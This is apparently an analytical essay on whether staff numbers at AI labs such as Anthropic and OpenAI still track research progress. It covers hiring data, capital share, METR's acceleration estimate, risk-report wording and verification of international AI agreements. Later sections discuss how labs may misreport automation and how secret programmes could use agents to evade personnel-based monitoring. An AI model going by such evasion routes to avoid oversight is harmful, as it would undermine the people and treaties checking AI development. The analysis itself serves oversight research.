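| OpenAI | Late 2024 | 1,500–2,000 | CIO and Leader; Financial Times sources |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Financial Times sources |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | About 160 | Financial Times sources |

Before the public filing, sources such as ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee* put Anthropic's headcount at "about 5,000". The filing has replaced that figure with a higher and more clearly dated one.

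Growth this fast means that many employees are new. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates from Anthropic's age and growth that its median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If staff grow 2.7-fold a year and nobody leaves, the total doubles in a little over eight months, so half of the employees have been there for less time than that. New employees count fully in a headcount from their first day, although they still have to learn how the lab works and take up colleagues' time while they do.

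Spending on staff is no better a guide to headcount. Anthropic's personnel expenses for the first half of 2026 were $3.152 billion, almost six times as much as a year earlier, while its staff grew perhaps two and a half times. Anthropic attributed the increase to headcount growth, but $1.9 billion of it was stock pay, the cost of which depends on the company's value as well as the number of recipients. In the third quarter Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Anyone who estimates a lab's research labour by dividing its wage bill by a typical wage, as Bloom and colleagues did for chip firms, would first have to remove such items.

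### Revenue per employee

Anthropic's revenue per employee rose almost fivefold in a year, but that ratio contains almost no information about research, including whether AI has made the company's researchers more productive.

Successful research can lower a lab's revenue per employee if the lab sells its better model for less. Nolan reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts made Anthropic's revenue about $600 million lower than it would otherwise have been. That is about $113,000 for each of its 5,300 employees.

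Revenue also lags behind research. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, but that slowdown doesn't mean its researchers became less productive. Customers were paying for models the company had already finished, and they could choose rival products. Research that began in the third quarter had hardly earned anything yet.

Anthropic's revenue per employee for the same year also varies with how it is calculated. Dividing twelve months of revenue by the September staff gives $6.6 million. The $9.4 million in ontargetish's headline comes from dividing $47 billion of annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, by the older estimate of 5,000 employees. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four and dividing by 5,300 employees gives $12.8 million.

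Comparing a lab's revenue per employee with that of other companies is even less informative about research, because the ratio depends on the industry. Epoch AI points out that financial firms can earn far more per employee than labour-intensive companies. The ratio also counts all employees, so a lab that hires a thousand salespeople lowers its revenue per employee immediately and raises it later if they sell well, even if its research doesn't change.

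### Whom the labs are hiring

Total headcount can grow much faster than research staff. Suppose that researchers made up half of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 and a quarter of its 5,300 employees in September 2026. Research staff would have grown 2.8-fold, from 470 to 1,325, while total headcount grew 5.6-fold. These shares are invented, but they show how much estimates of growth in research staff can depend on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that researchers stay a constant proportion of all employees.

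There is good reason to expect researchers' share of staff to fall. OpenAI meant to put most of its new hires into product development, engineering, research and sales, according to the Financial Times. It still wanted more researchers, then, but research was only one of the four areas. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) connected the plan with a push to sell to businesses, when payment data suggested that OpenAI was losing such customers to Anthropic. CIO and Leader adds that the company needed more staff for legal, policy and global operations. A company with more customers in more countries needs these staff whether or not AI does its research.

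Junior positions also make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on knowledge of a technical field or skill in implementation. Co-founder Jack Clark explained the preference for experience by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

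The Decoder ran the interview with Clark under a headline that goes further, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Wilmers and colleagues found a smaller junior share, but the number of junior hires could still have risen. If a lab used to hire 100 technical people a year, 40 of them junior, and now hires 300, 60 of them junior, the junior share has fallen from 40% to 20% even though the lab hires 20 more junior people a year.

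It is also uncertain whether AI caused the fall in the junior share. Wilmers and colleagues report that it happened while agents were rapidly taking on more work. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But in the same period Anthropic became rich and famous enough to attract almost anyone, and a company where half the staff are newcomers needs experienced people to lead them. Anthropic's executives also have a commercial interest in attributing the change to AI, because the company sells the product that supposedly makes junior engineers unnecessary. Checking whether the junior share fell most on the teams that use agents most would be one way to separate the causes.

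The shift towards experienced hires also complicates output per employee, which should rise when a company hires more senior people even if AI contributes nothing. Wilmers and colleagues partly deal with this by following the same employees over time. These employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase doesn't come only from better recruits. However, employees may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it.

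### What a job posting records

A job posting shows that a lab intended to hire, but not whether anyone took the job or whether the staff grew. The lab still has to interview candidates and get one to accept an offer. That person may not start until months later, and other employees leave in the meantime.

The number of postings also differs from the number of positions. A lab that is always hiring research engineers may leave a single advertisement up for years and hire fifty people through it. Another may list one position three times because it could be filled in any of three cities, and job boards that copy one another's listings can add more duplicates. The report on DeepSeek's September 2026 recruitment drive is unusually informative because it gave the number of positions.

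A count of open postings depends on how long each stays open:

open postings = new postings per month × average months open

The number of jobs listed on a lab's website depends on how quickly the lab fills them as well as how many people it hires. If a lab posts 100 jobs a month and each stays up for four months, its website will list 400. If the lab becomes more attractive to applicants, or uses AI to sort applications, it may fill the same jobs in two months. The website will then list only 200, although the lab is hiring as many people as before. Recording when each posting appears and disappears, and counting the new ones, is a better method. Even then, a lab may remove a posting because it has filled the job or because it has decided not to fill it.

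Labs fill many jobs without advertising them. A senior researcher may join a lab because a former colleague calls, and a lab that buys a start-up gets its whole team. If labs now prefer experienced people, they may be making a growing share of their research hires in these ways. Postings for research jobs could then decline while research hiring held steady, and the decline would look like an effect of automation.

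Postings are much better at showing where a lab is heading. They name sites, teams and skills, often before the lab announces anything. Anthropic, for instance, is building its own dedicated computing infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct. A monitor would expect advertisements for people who plan and run data centres well before the capacity is ready. A lab that starts to advertise for chip designers, or opens a research office in a new country, has revealed a decision, even if nobody can tell how many people it will hire.

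The wording of job postings can be more useful than their number. If a lab sought research engineers to write training code in 2024, but to direct agents and check their results in 2026, the job has changed under the same title. A monitor could save the posting for the same role every few months and compare the versions with little effort.

Specialities missing from a lab's job postings are harder to interpret. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that AI helped them succeed at tasks outside their normal expertise. A researcher who can use AI to build a web page for displaying experiment results doesn't need to ask a web developer. The lab may therefore stop advertising for web developers even though it is doing more web development than before.

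### "They are still hiring, so people still matter"

Continued hiring is evidence that labs expect people to be useful. One possible reason is that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce, as Wilmers and colleagues conclude in Anthropic's study. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. As long as attention is the limit, research should keep rising with headcount.

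But a lab hires someone when it expects the person to be worth the pay, which can be true even if headcount is a poor measure of research. In the earlier example of a lab with 1,000 researchers and agents that do ten times as much work, hiring 100 more people increases staff by 10 percent but total labour by only 0.9 percent. If research rises in proportion to total labour and the lab values its research at $20 billion a year, the gain is worth about $180 million. At $1 million per person, the hires cost $100 million, so they are still worth making.

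Anthropic can afford to hire people whose contribution is small or uncertain, which makes this kind of hiring more likely. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, and its personnel expenses were about $3 billion for half a year. Employees can also reduce the shortage of attention without new hires. Wilmers and colleagues describe them building tools to monitor their agents and make the agents' work easier to follow.

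A lab can hire today without expecting to need more people later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as saying that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI. On that reading, Anthropic multiplied its staff while planning for AI to take over much of their research. Doing both makes sense if people are needed to build the system that later replaces them. In Fourie's model, the research team grows until AI does most of the execution, then shrinks.

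### "They have stopped hiring, so research has slowed"

A slowdown in hiring is just as ambiguous. Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring after growing from about 300 to 950 people that year. Anthropic still released Claude Code in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4 in May, so an analyst who equated staff growth with research would have underestimated its 2025. Agents can't have caused the slowdown, because AI was still writing very little of the company's code. A monitor who saw the same slowdown in 2026 would probably attribute it to automation, and could also be wrong.

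Companies' own explanations need similar care, because a company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Semafor observed in March 2026 that more American companies were laying people off or pausing hiring, often citing AI as the reason. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that in July Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the company's hiring study, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. However, economy-wide figures can hide changes in a few occupations, and frontier labs use AI far more than most employers.

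A hiring freeze would be a good sign of slower research if the lab had run out of money, because it would then have to cut its computing as well. But if the lab froze hiring while renting more chips and running more agents, its research could be speeding up, even though the staff data would look the same as in the first case.

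## Signs that staff numbers no longer track research

The two hiring freezes look alike in staff data because they differ only in the lab's computing and results. To find out whether headcount still tracks research, a monitor needs figures for the lab's research staff, the computing it used for research, and some measure of its research output, all over the same period.

### What a test needs

Suppose that a lab's pace of progress depends on its research staff and its research computing:

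pace = u × staff^a × computing^b

The exponents a and b are elasticities, and u stands for everything else that affects output. Better AI tools raise u, and it falls as the easy ideas run out. A level shift raises u by a similar factor at every lab, and divergence makes u differ from lab to lab. Output stops responding to headcount as a falls towards zero.

The simplest test is to compare a lab with its own past. If its staff and computing keep growing at the same rates as before agents did much of the work, but its models start to improve twice as fast, the old relation between staff and output no longer holds.

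This comparison can't reveal a change in a because labs have tended to add people and chips at similar rates. If both triple, the formula gives three times the pace whether a = 0.55 and b = 0.45 or a = 0 and b = 1. To learn whether extra people still make a difference, an analyst needs a case in which staff changed while computing and agents did not.

### Three measures of output

One measure of research output is how much the computing needed to reach a fixed test score falls each year. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that labs with human researchers reduce it about fourfold a year. In the paper's scenarios, automated researchers could increase that rate by a fifth, to 4.8-fold, double it to eightfold, or, in an extreme case, raise it to 40-fold. An analyst whose estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.5 would notice the doubling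 but not the one-fifth increase.

A lab can also become more efficient without improving its best results. Chan and colleagues point out that reaching 50 percent on a test might take less computing every year while the best achievable score stays at 75 percent. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency also comes from bigger computers. Chan's group cites a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same result in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. A lab that bought more chips would have seen the transformer's benefit roughly quadruple with no new ideas or extra staff.

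In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure as a basis for common limits on how capable models may become. The measure is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019 and now uses its own unpublished code as the test text, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The result is called a loss, and lower is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 with GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open problems in mathematics once it reached about 0.76. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would make a guess as uncertain as predicting the next fragment of text. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

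Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards them for good results. A lab can change its measured loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. And a cap on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

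The third objection concerns limits, but the first two apply equally to a test of headcount. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and still scores below o1 and o3. The difference came from research done after pretraining, so loss doesn't measure it.

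Using pretraining loss to measure research output could wrongly suggest that headcount no longer tracks research. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds from OpenAI's figures that pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's total staff grew nearly sixfold between the start of 2024 and March 2026. An analyst who relied on loss would conclude that these staff had achieved almost nothing, but most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training. The shape of the loss curve may also be partly due to how loss was measured, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and acknowledges that its sample of test code is small.

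Test losses from different labs aren't comparable either, because each lab tests on its own code. Kaplan would compare only the slopes of the curves.

A capability index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's index jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic adapted the method for AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones (see the reference page *Epoch AI*). An index does register gains from reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that labs can tune their models to the tests, and some do so more than others.

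An index can also change pace for reasons unrelated to agents. Epoch AI found that from about April 2024 the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast as before. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through problems step by step. Agents did very little of the labs' work at the time. Epoch AI also found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined.

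Epoch AI combines its index with data on the compute used to train each model to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software. This correction brings the index closer to measuring research output, so the corrected index is better for testing headcount as a measure of research than loss or a fixed score. Outsiders can calculate it only for released models whose training compute they can estimate.

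### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 comes closest to the test, because the team saw internal data on all three quantities. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

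Faster hiring doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic's total staff grew 2.3- to 2.9-fold in the year to September 2026, slightly more slowly than in 2024. Lorica reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it either, and METR is confident about that. A forecaster who relied on staff growth would have expected no acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out in steps how much more labour it would have taken. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment.

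1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better software. If training runs grow as before and total progress doubles, software has to speed up by more than two. Suppose each had supplied one unit of progress a year. To go from two units to four, software has to supply three. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Software improves through researchers' labour and through experiments that need computing. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments grows as before, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
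3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. After several months, Cotra's rough figure is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's result. This is weak support for that result because people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

The second step is open to challenge, because Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand its research computing in proportion. Counting that expansion brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's tentative 80 percent. Tadepalli's model gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research computing an exponent of 0.45. If both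 double, software progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46, so AI would account for 46 percent of the gain.

The two findings don't contradict each other, because METR ruled out computing for training, not computing for experiments. But Tadepalli's argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, and Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence that could confirm or refute it.

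On both accounts, the extra progress didn't come from extra hiring, so the dispute mainly affects how to correct the headcount measure. If Tadepalli is right, an analyst could recover much of the old relation between headcount and research by adding research computing, which outsiders can at least estimate. The analyst would also need to know the uplift if Cotra is right.

Neither account shows whether one more researcher still adds much. If the agents work alongside the staff, a tenfold uplift means that people supply a tenth of the labour. Losing a tenth of them then reduces the lab's total labour by only 1 percent, so headcount means almost nothing. Cotra instead describes the uplift as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, and Anthropic probably couldn't have matched this by hiring any number of people. In that case, each researcher who leaves takes away ten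 people's work, and losing a tenth of the staff reduces the labour by a tenth, so headcount means as much as it did before the agents.

The acceleration is also uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or nearer 3. It gets a lower figure when it includes other developers' models, and it suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to tests than other developers' models are.

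### Signs inside a lab

METR needed eleven weeks and confidential data. Besides computing efficiency, four of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose could be used to check regularly whether headcount still tracks research.

One indicator is headcount itself, by team and seniority, together with the spread of researchers' performance. If headcount no longer tracks research, staff might shrink while output doesn't fall. The gap between researchers might also widen, if AI tools make some people far more productive than others. Suppose that ten researchers out of a hundred each produce ten times as much as any of the rest. Headcount falls by ten whichever ten people leave, but the lab loses 53 percent of its output if they are the top ten and 5 percent if they are any ten of the others.

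Staff numbers also change with funding, the labour market and strategy, and they may rise until the last human bottleneck disappears. Staff performance is harder to judge than headcount. Chan and colleagues suggest salaries, computing budgets, code commits or completed targets as rough guides, but a bidding war for famous researchers would widen the spread of salaries even if AI played no part. Outsiders can see little of this information beyond headcounts and hiring trends.

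A change in how researchers spend their time is another possible sign. A lab could use software to classify what is on its researchers' screens and record the hours they spend writing code, designing experiments, directing agents or checking agents' work. A large shift from coding and experiment design to directing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation, although new company priorities could also cause such a shift, and the software would miss thinking done away from a screen. Only the lab can collect such data, and employees may object. Even so, a report that OpenAI published on its research in November 2026 included a section on where researchers spend their time.

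A lab's need for researchers depends on how much agent work each of them can check in an hour. If an agent-workday takes an hour to check, one person can keep up with eight agents, and a lab that wants to run more has to hire. A lab whose researchers spend all day checking may therefore depend on its headcount more than ever. If checking an agent-workday takes fifteen minutes, one person can keep up with 32 agents. A fall in checking time per agent-workday, with no rise in errors, would be a better sign that people matter less.

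Chan and colleagues also propose capital share, the percentage of research and development (R&D) spending that goes to computing:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

The capital share of a lab's R&D spending should rise as agents take over work. Labs already record R&D spending for budgets and taxes, so the share would be easy to calculate but just as easy to misread. Suppose a lab's capital share rises from 80 to 90 percent while its spending on staff stays the same. The table gives two explanations, with invented figures in millions of dollars.

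| | Before | After: larger training runs | After: more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and other costs | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Computing for agents | 40 | 90 | 540 |
| Other research computing | 760 | 1,710 | 1,260 |
| Capital share | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Agents' share of research computing | 5% | 5% | 30% |

The capital share is the same in both cases, but the agents' share of research computing stays at 5 percent if the lab has only scaled everything up and rises to 30 percent if it has handed work to agents. Even in the second case, only half of the extra $1 billion went to agents.

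The lab's capital share could also rise from 80 to 90 percent if it cut staff costs by 56 percent without buying any chips, or if the price of its computing rose to 2.25 times its original level. Higher pay can also hide automation. If salaries and stock awards doubled, the original lab's capital share would fall from 80 to 67 percent, even if agents were taking over at the same time. Anthropic's stock pay has been growing fast enough to make this a practical concern.

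Outsiders probably couldn't detect a ten-point change in capital's share of a company's research spending. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on serving customers. It can't separate staff costs from other costs in the remaining $2.9 billion. If training counts as capital, capital's share of research spending was 59 percent if the whole remainder went to research staff, and close to 100 percent if hardly any of it did.

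The agents' share comes from the last of the four measures, the distribution of computing between training, evaluation, experiments, agents for the lab's own use and service to customers. Chan and colleagues would watch for a shift towards the lab's own agents, especially relative to service to customers, since a growing company uses more of both. Models that need less computing can mask the shift, because agents could do twice the work with the same chips. Labs may also classify the same work differently. In reinforcement learning, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at practice exercises, and the computing used by an agent that prepares those exercises could count as training or as internal use. Reclassifying such work could raise the agents' share from 5 to 30 percent at once.

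Labs track their computing closely but keep the breakdown secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of how much computing five large developers use for R&D and for running models. Such estimates, which start from spending or chip numbers, can't break computing down into individual uses. In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of its own computing allocation as one of three measurements it wants frontier labs to share.

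A large share of work done by agents shows that a lab relies on them, but not whether they replace people or need people to direct them. The best evidence on that question would come from comparing small and large teams with the same computing power. If the small teams get as much done, headcount no longer tracks output.

### Natural experiments

Comparisons between teams or labs are misleading when managers give the best people the most chips. Economists avoid such problems by using natural experiments, which are events that change one input for reasons unrelated to the others.

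In July and August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on some of its models for safety reasons, which shifted computing to others. OpenAI's September report on its research charts how chip allocation changed under the safety measures, according to a Korean summary, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026). The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what its leaders called "a real competitive cost".

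These events changed the use of the chips and left the staff in place, so they can't show what more or fewer people would have done. Their appeal is that the decision came from safety concerns and had nothing to do with hiring. They also aren't a clean test of computing, because researchers can follow the chips to another model, and a slowdown on one project may come with faster work elsewhere. If a restriction also keeps researchers from using their best agents, it changes u as well. And an interruption of a few weeks would be hard to detect in a model that took many months to build.

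A mass departure would change the number of staff directly, but the people who leave together are seldom a random sample. They may follow a leader, and the lab then loses more judgement and unwritten knowledge than their number suggests. Layoffs tend to have a smaller effect than the number dismissed suggests, because a lab picks the people it can best do without. In the example of a hundred researchers, a lab that dismissed ten of the less productive ones would lose only 5 percent of its output, and an observer who expected a 10 percent loss might credit agents with the difference. Labs also tend to lay people off when they change strategy, which means they reallocate computing at the same time.

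Another approach is to compare small new labs with older ones. DeepSeek and the young Anthropic both made substantial progress with few people, but DeepSeek had plenty of chips, many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI, and both could build on older labs' work. Anthropic's deliberate hiring slowdown in 2024 allows a better comparison because it happened within one lab. However, the models of early 2025 drew on research that had begun before the slowdown, and there is no matching record of how much computing the lab used.

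None of these cases cleanly tests whether staff numbers still track research. OpenAI's restrictions came when agents were already doing much of the work, but they did not change the staff. The small new teams and Anthropic's hiring slowdown came earlier, so they can only show how loosely staff numbers tracked research before then. A clean test would need a sudden change in research staff, unrelated to their quality, at a lab whose chips and agents stayed the same. It would also need an output measure that covered unreleased models for at least a year after the change.

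A lab could run trials to test whether adding researchers still matters. Chan and colleagues propose having people alone, AI alone, and people with AI attempt the same research tasks. The gap between the last two groups measures what people still add. If it closed, that would be direct evidence that another researcher no longer matters for that kind of task. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled participants, and the results depend on how skilled those participants are and on the choice of tasks. Short, well-defined tasks favour AI working alone.

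The table matches the three kinds of decoupling to the evidence so far.

| Kind of decoupling | Best sign | Commonest false alarm | Verdict on present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift: everyone's output rises by a similar factor | Models at several labs improve faster than growth in staff and research computing predicts, and by similar factors | A new training method, such as reasoning in 2024, or extra computing for experiments | Likely that output per researcher has risen at Anthropic; no proof that the factor is similar elsewhere |
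| Divergence: uplift differs between labs | Labs with similar growth in staff and computing speed up by different factors, each measured against its own past | Differences in how far labs tune models to tests, or in how long they hold models back | Plausible, since labs use agents to different degrees, but nobody has measured it |
| Loss of response: output no longer depends on staff | Research staff changes, chips and agents don't, and output stays on course | Layoffs of the least productive staff, or results from work that began before the change | Not shown; people still step in on many long tasks, which makes a complete loss unlikely for now |

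### Late signs and reasons to misreport

Most of these signs arrive late. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures record automation that has already happened, and that there may be much less time to respond by the time a worrying trend shows. The delay is worst for outsiders, who can miss a change of pace while it is under way if they wait for releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, could see a case from public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that reading became untenable once the models Anthropic had kept internal were added.

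The signs also depend on what labs choose to report. Labs that sell coding agents, or that want to impress investors or recruits, have a reason to describe their own research as highly automated. A lab that fears regulation has a reason to play automation down, as Chan and colleagues note, and the same lab can have both incentives.

Anthropic's 2026 reports show how much wording can matter. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI rather than extra computing plausibly explains the increase. The public version of its August risk report put AI's effect below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered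 a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

No method described so far can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result sound more definite than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra notes that by early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

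Some measures are easier to distort than others, and staff surveys are among the weakest. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it thought the employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Capital share is harder to distort because it comes from accounts that a lab also needs for its taxes. The agents' share of computing is more useful, but it isn't tied to accounts of this kind. A lab could report very different shares of spending depending on whether it valued its agents' work at the price customers pay or at the much lower cost of running the chips.

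Outside evaluators can reduce the problem, but they depend on the lab for access. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to redact it. Kaplan's December post again suggests placing evaluators inside the labs. The Rupture Brief finds that OpenAI's proposals for limits don't include this.

Even when labs report honestly and promptly, headcount can miss a large change in how fast they could do research. Suppose agents do 95 percent of a lab's research and people do the rest. By Amdahl's law, the lab can work at most 20 times as fast as it would without agents. If the agents' share rises to 99 percent, the limit rises to 100 times. An index of automation would rise only from 95 to 99, and headcount might not change.

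## What staff data could still tell the monitor of an AI agreement

A government that signs an agreement to limit AI development will want to know whether the other parties are complying. Its monitors would look for prohibited research programmes, which the people running them would try to hide. Software research leaves few physical traces, so staff data look like a promising way to find these programmes.

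Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that much of the research needs few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 came from experiments on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips.

That is below the limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such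 chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Techniques that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a programme that wants to build a frontier model will eventually need more chips. That will make it easier to find, but it may have done much of its research by then.

People are harder to hide than eight chips because an employer has to recruit them, pay them and give them somewhere to work, and former colleagues may notice that they have gone. There may also be few enough of them to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But the number is much larger if the relevant people include everyone who attends the top AI conferences, about 70,000, or the millions with at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

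### What the proposals ask of staff

Verification proposals rely heavily on people but rarely involve counting them. Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms does not include a staff count, and neither do the ten in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Scher does suggest that intelligence services look for signs of hiring in financial records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what a country does with thousands of AI chips. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These personnel measures depend on secrets being hard to keep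 in a large group. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, although the companies define contributors differently.

MIRI's draft treaty provides for interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring of the employment status of people who have done restricted research or work in neighbouring fields. The employment monitoring comes closest to a count. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work. With a similar register of researchers, the monitor of an AI agreement could count how many had left for an employer nobody could identify.

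The most sceptical of these studies is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They consider whether a state could prove that it manages its researchers as agreed and has no others. A state can credibly account for what a known team did, but it can hardly prove that no other team exists. They consider it far easier to account for all advanced AI chips than for everyone who might know a particular fact, and suggest that monitoring digital systems may be a better use of effort.

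Most of these measures collect what people disclose, deliberately or by accident, so they can expose a programme of five people if one of them talks. Baker and colleagues warn that automation weakens this kind of evidence by leaving fewer people who could talk. A headcount is informative only if prohibited programmes tend to have more researchers than innocent organisations do. Automation weakens headcounts more directly, because a programme can do the same research with fewer people.

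### How much a count is worth

Suppose a monitor is watching 1,000 organisations, 100 of which run a prohibited programme. Before looking at staff data, the monitor should put the chance that a given organisation runs one at 10 percent. Of the 900 organisations without one, 90 have a large research staff for some permitted purpose. The table compares a world in which 90 percent of prohibited programmes need a large research staff with one in which agents do so much of the work that only 30 percent need one. All these figures are invented.

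| | 90% of programmes need a large staff | 30% of programmes need a large staff |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes with a large staff | 90 | 30 |
| Innocent organisations with a large staff | 90 | 90 |
| **Chance of a programme if the staff is large** | **50%** | **25%** |
| Programmes with a small staff | 10 | 70 |
| Innocent organisations with a small staff | 810 | 810 |
| **Chance of a programme if the staff is small** | **1.2%** | **8%** |

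Each chance is the number of programmes with a staff of that size divided by the total number of organisations with a staff of that size. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence.

When most programmes need many people, finding a small staff lowers the chance that an organisation is running one from 10 percent to 1.2 percent, and a monitor could reasonably move on to the next organisation. When few programmes need many people, the same finding lowers the chance only to 8 percent. A monitor who cleared every organisation with a small staff would miss 10 programmes in the first case and 70 in the second. Finding a large staff raises the chance to 50 percent in the first case but only 25 percent in the second. If only 10 percent of programmes needed a large staff, the same as the share of innocent organisations that have one, staff size would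 not help the monitor tell the two apart.

The 90 percent figure may be too high for secret programmes even without agents. Wasil and colleagues list keeping an organisation small as a way to avoid whistleblowers. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the world's effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If that effort now takes the 5,000 technical staff of the top companies, the remainder would be equivalent to 50 to 500 people, possibly spread over several programmes. Agents reduce how much research a secret programme gives up by staying small.

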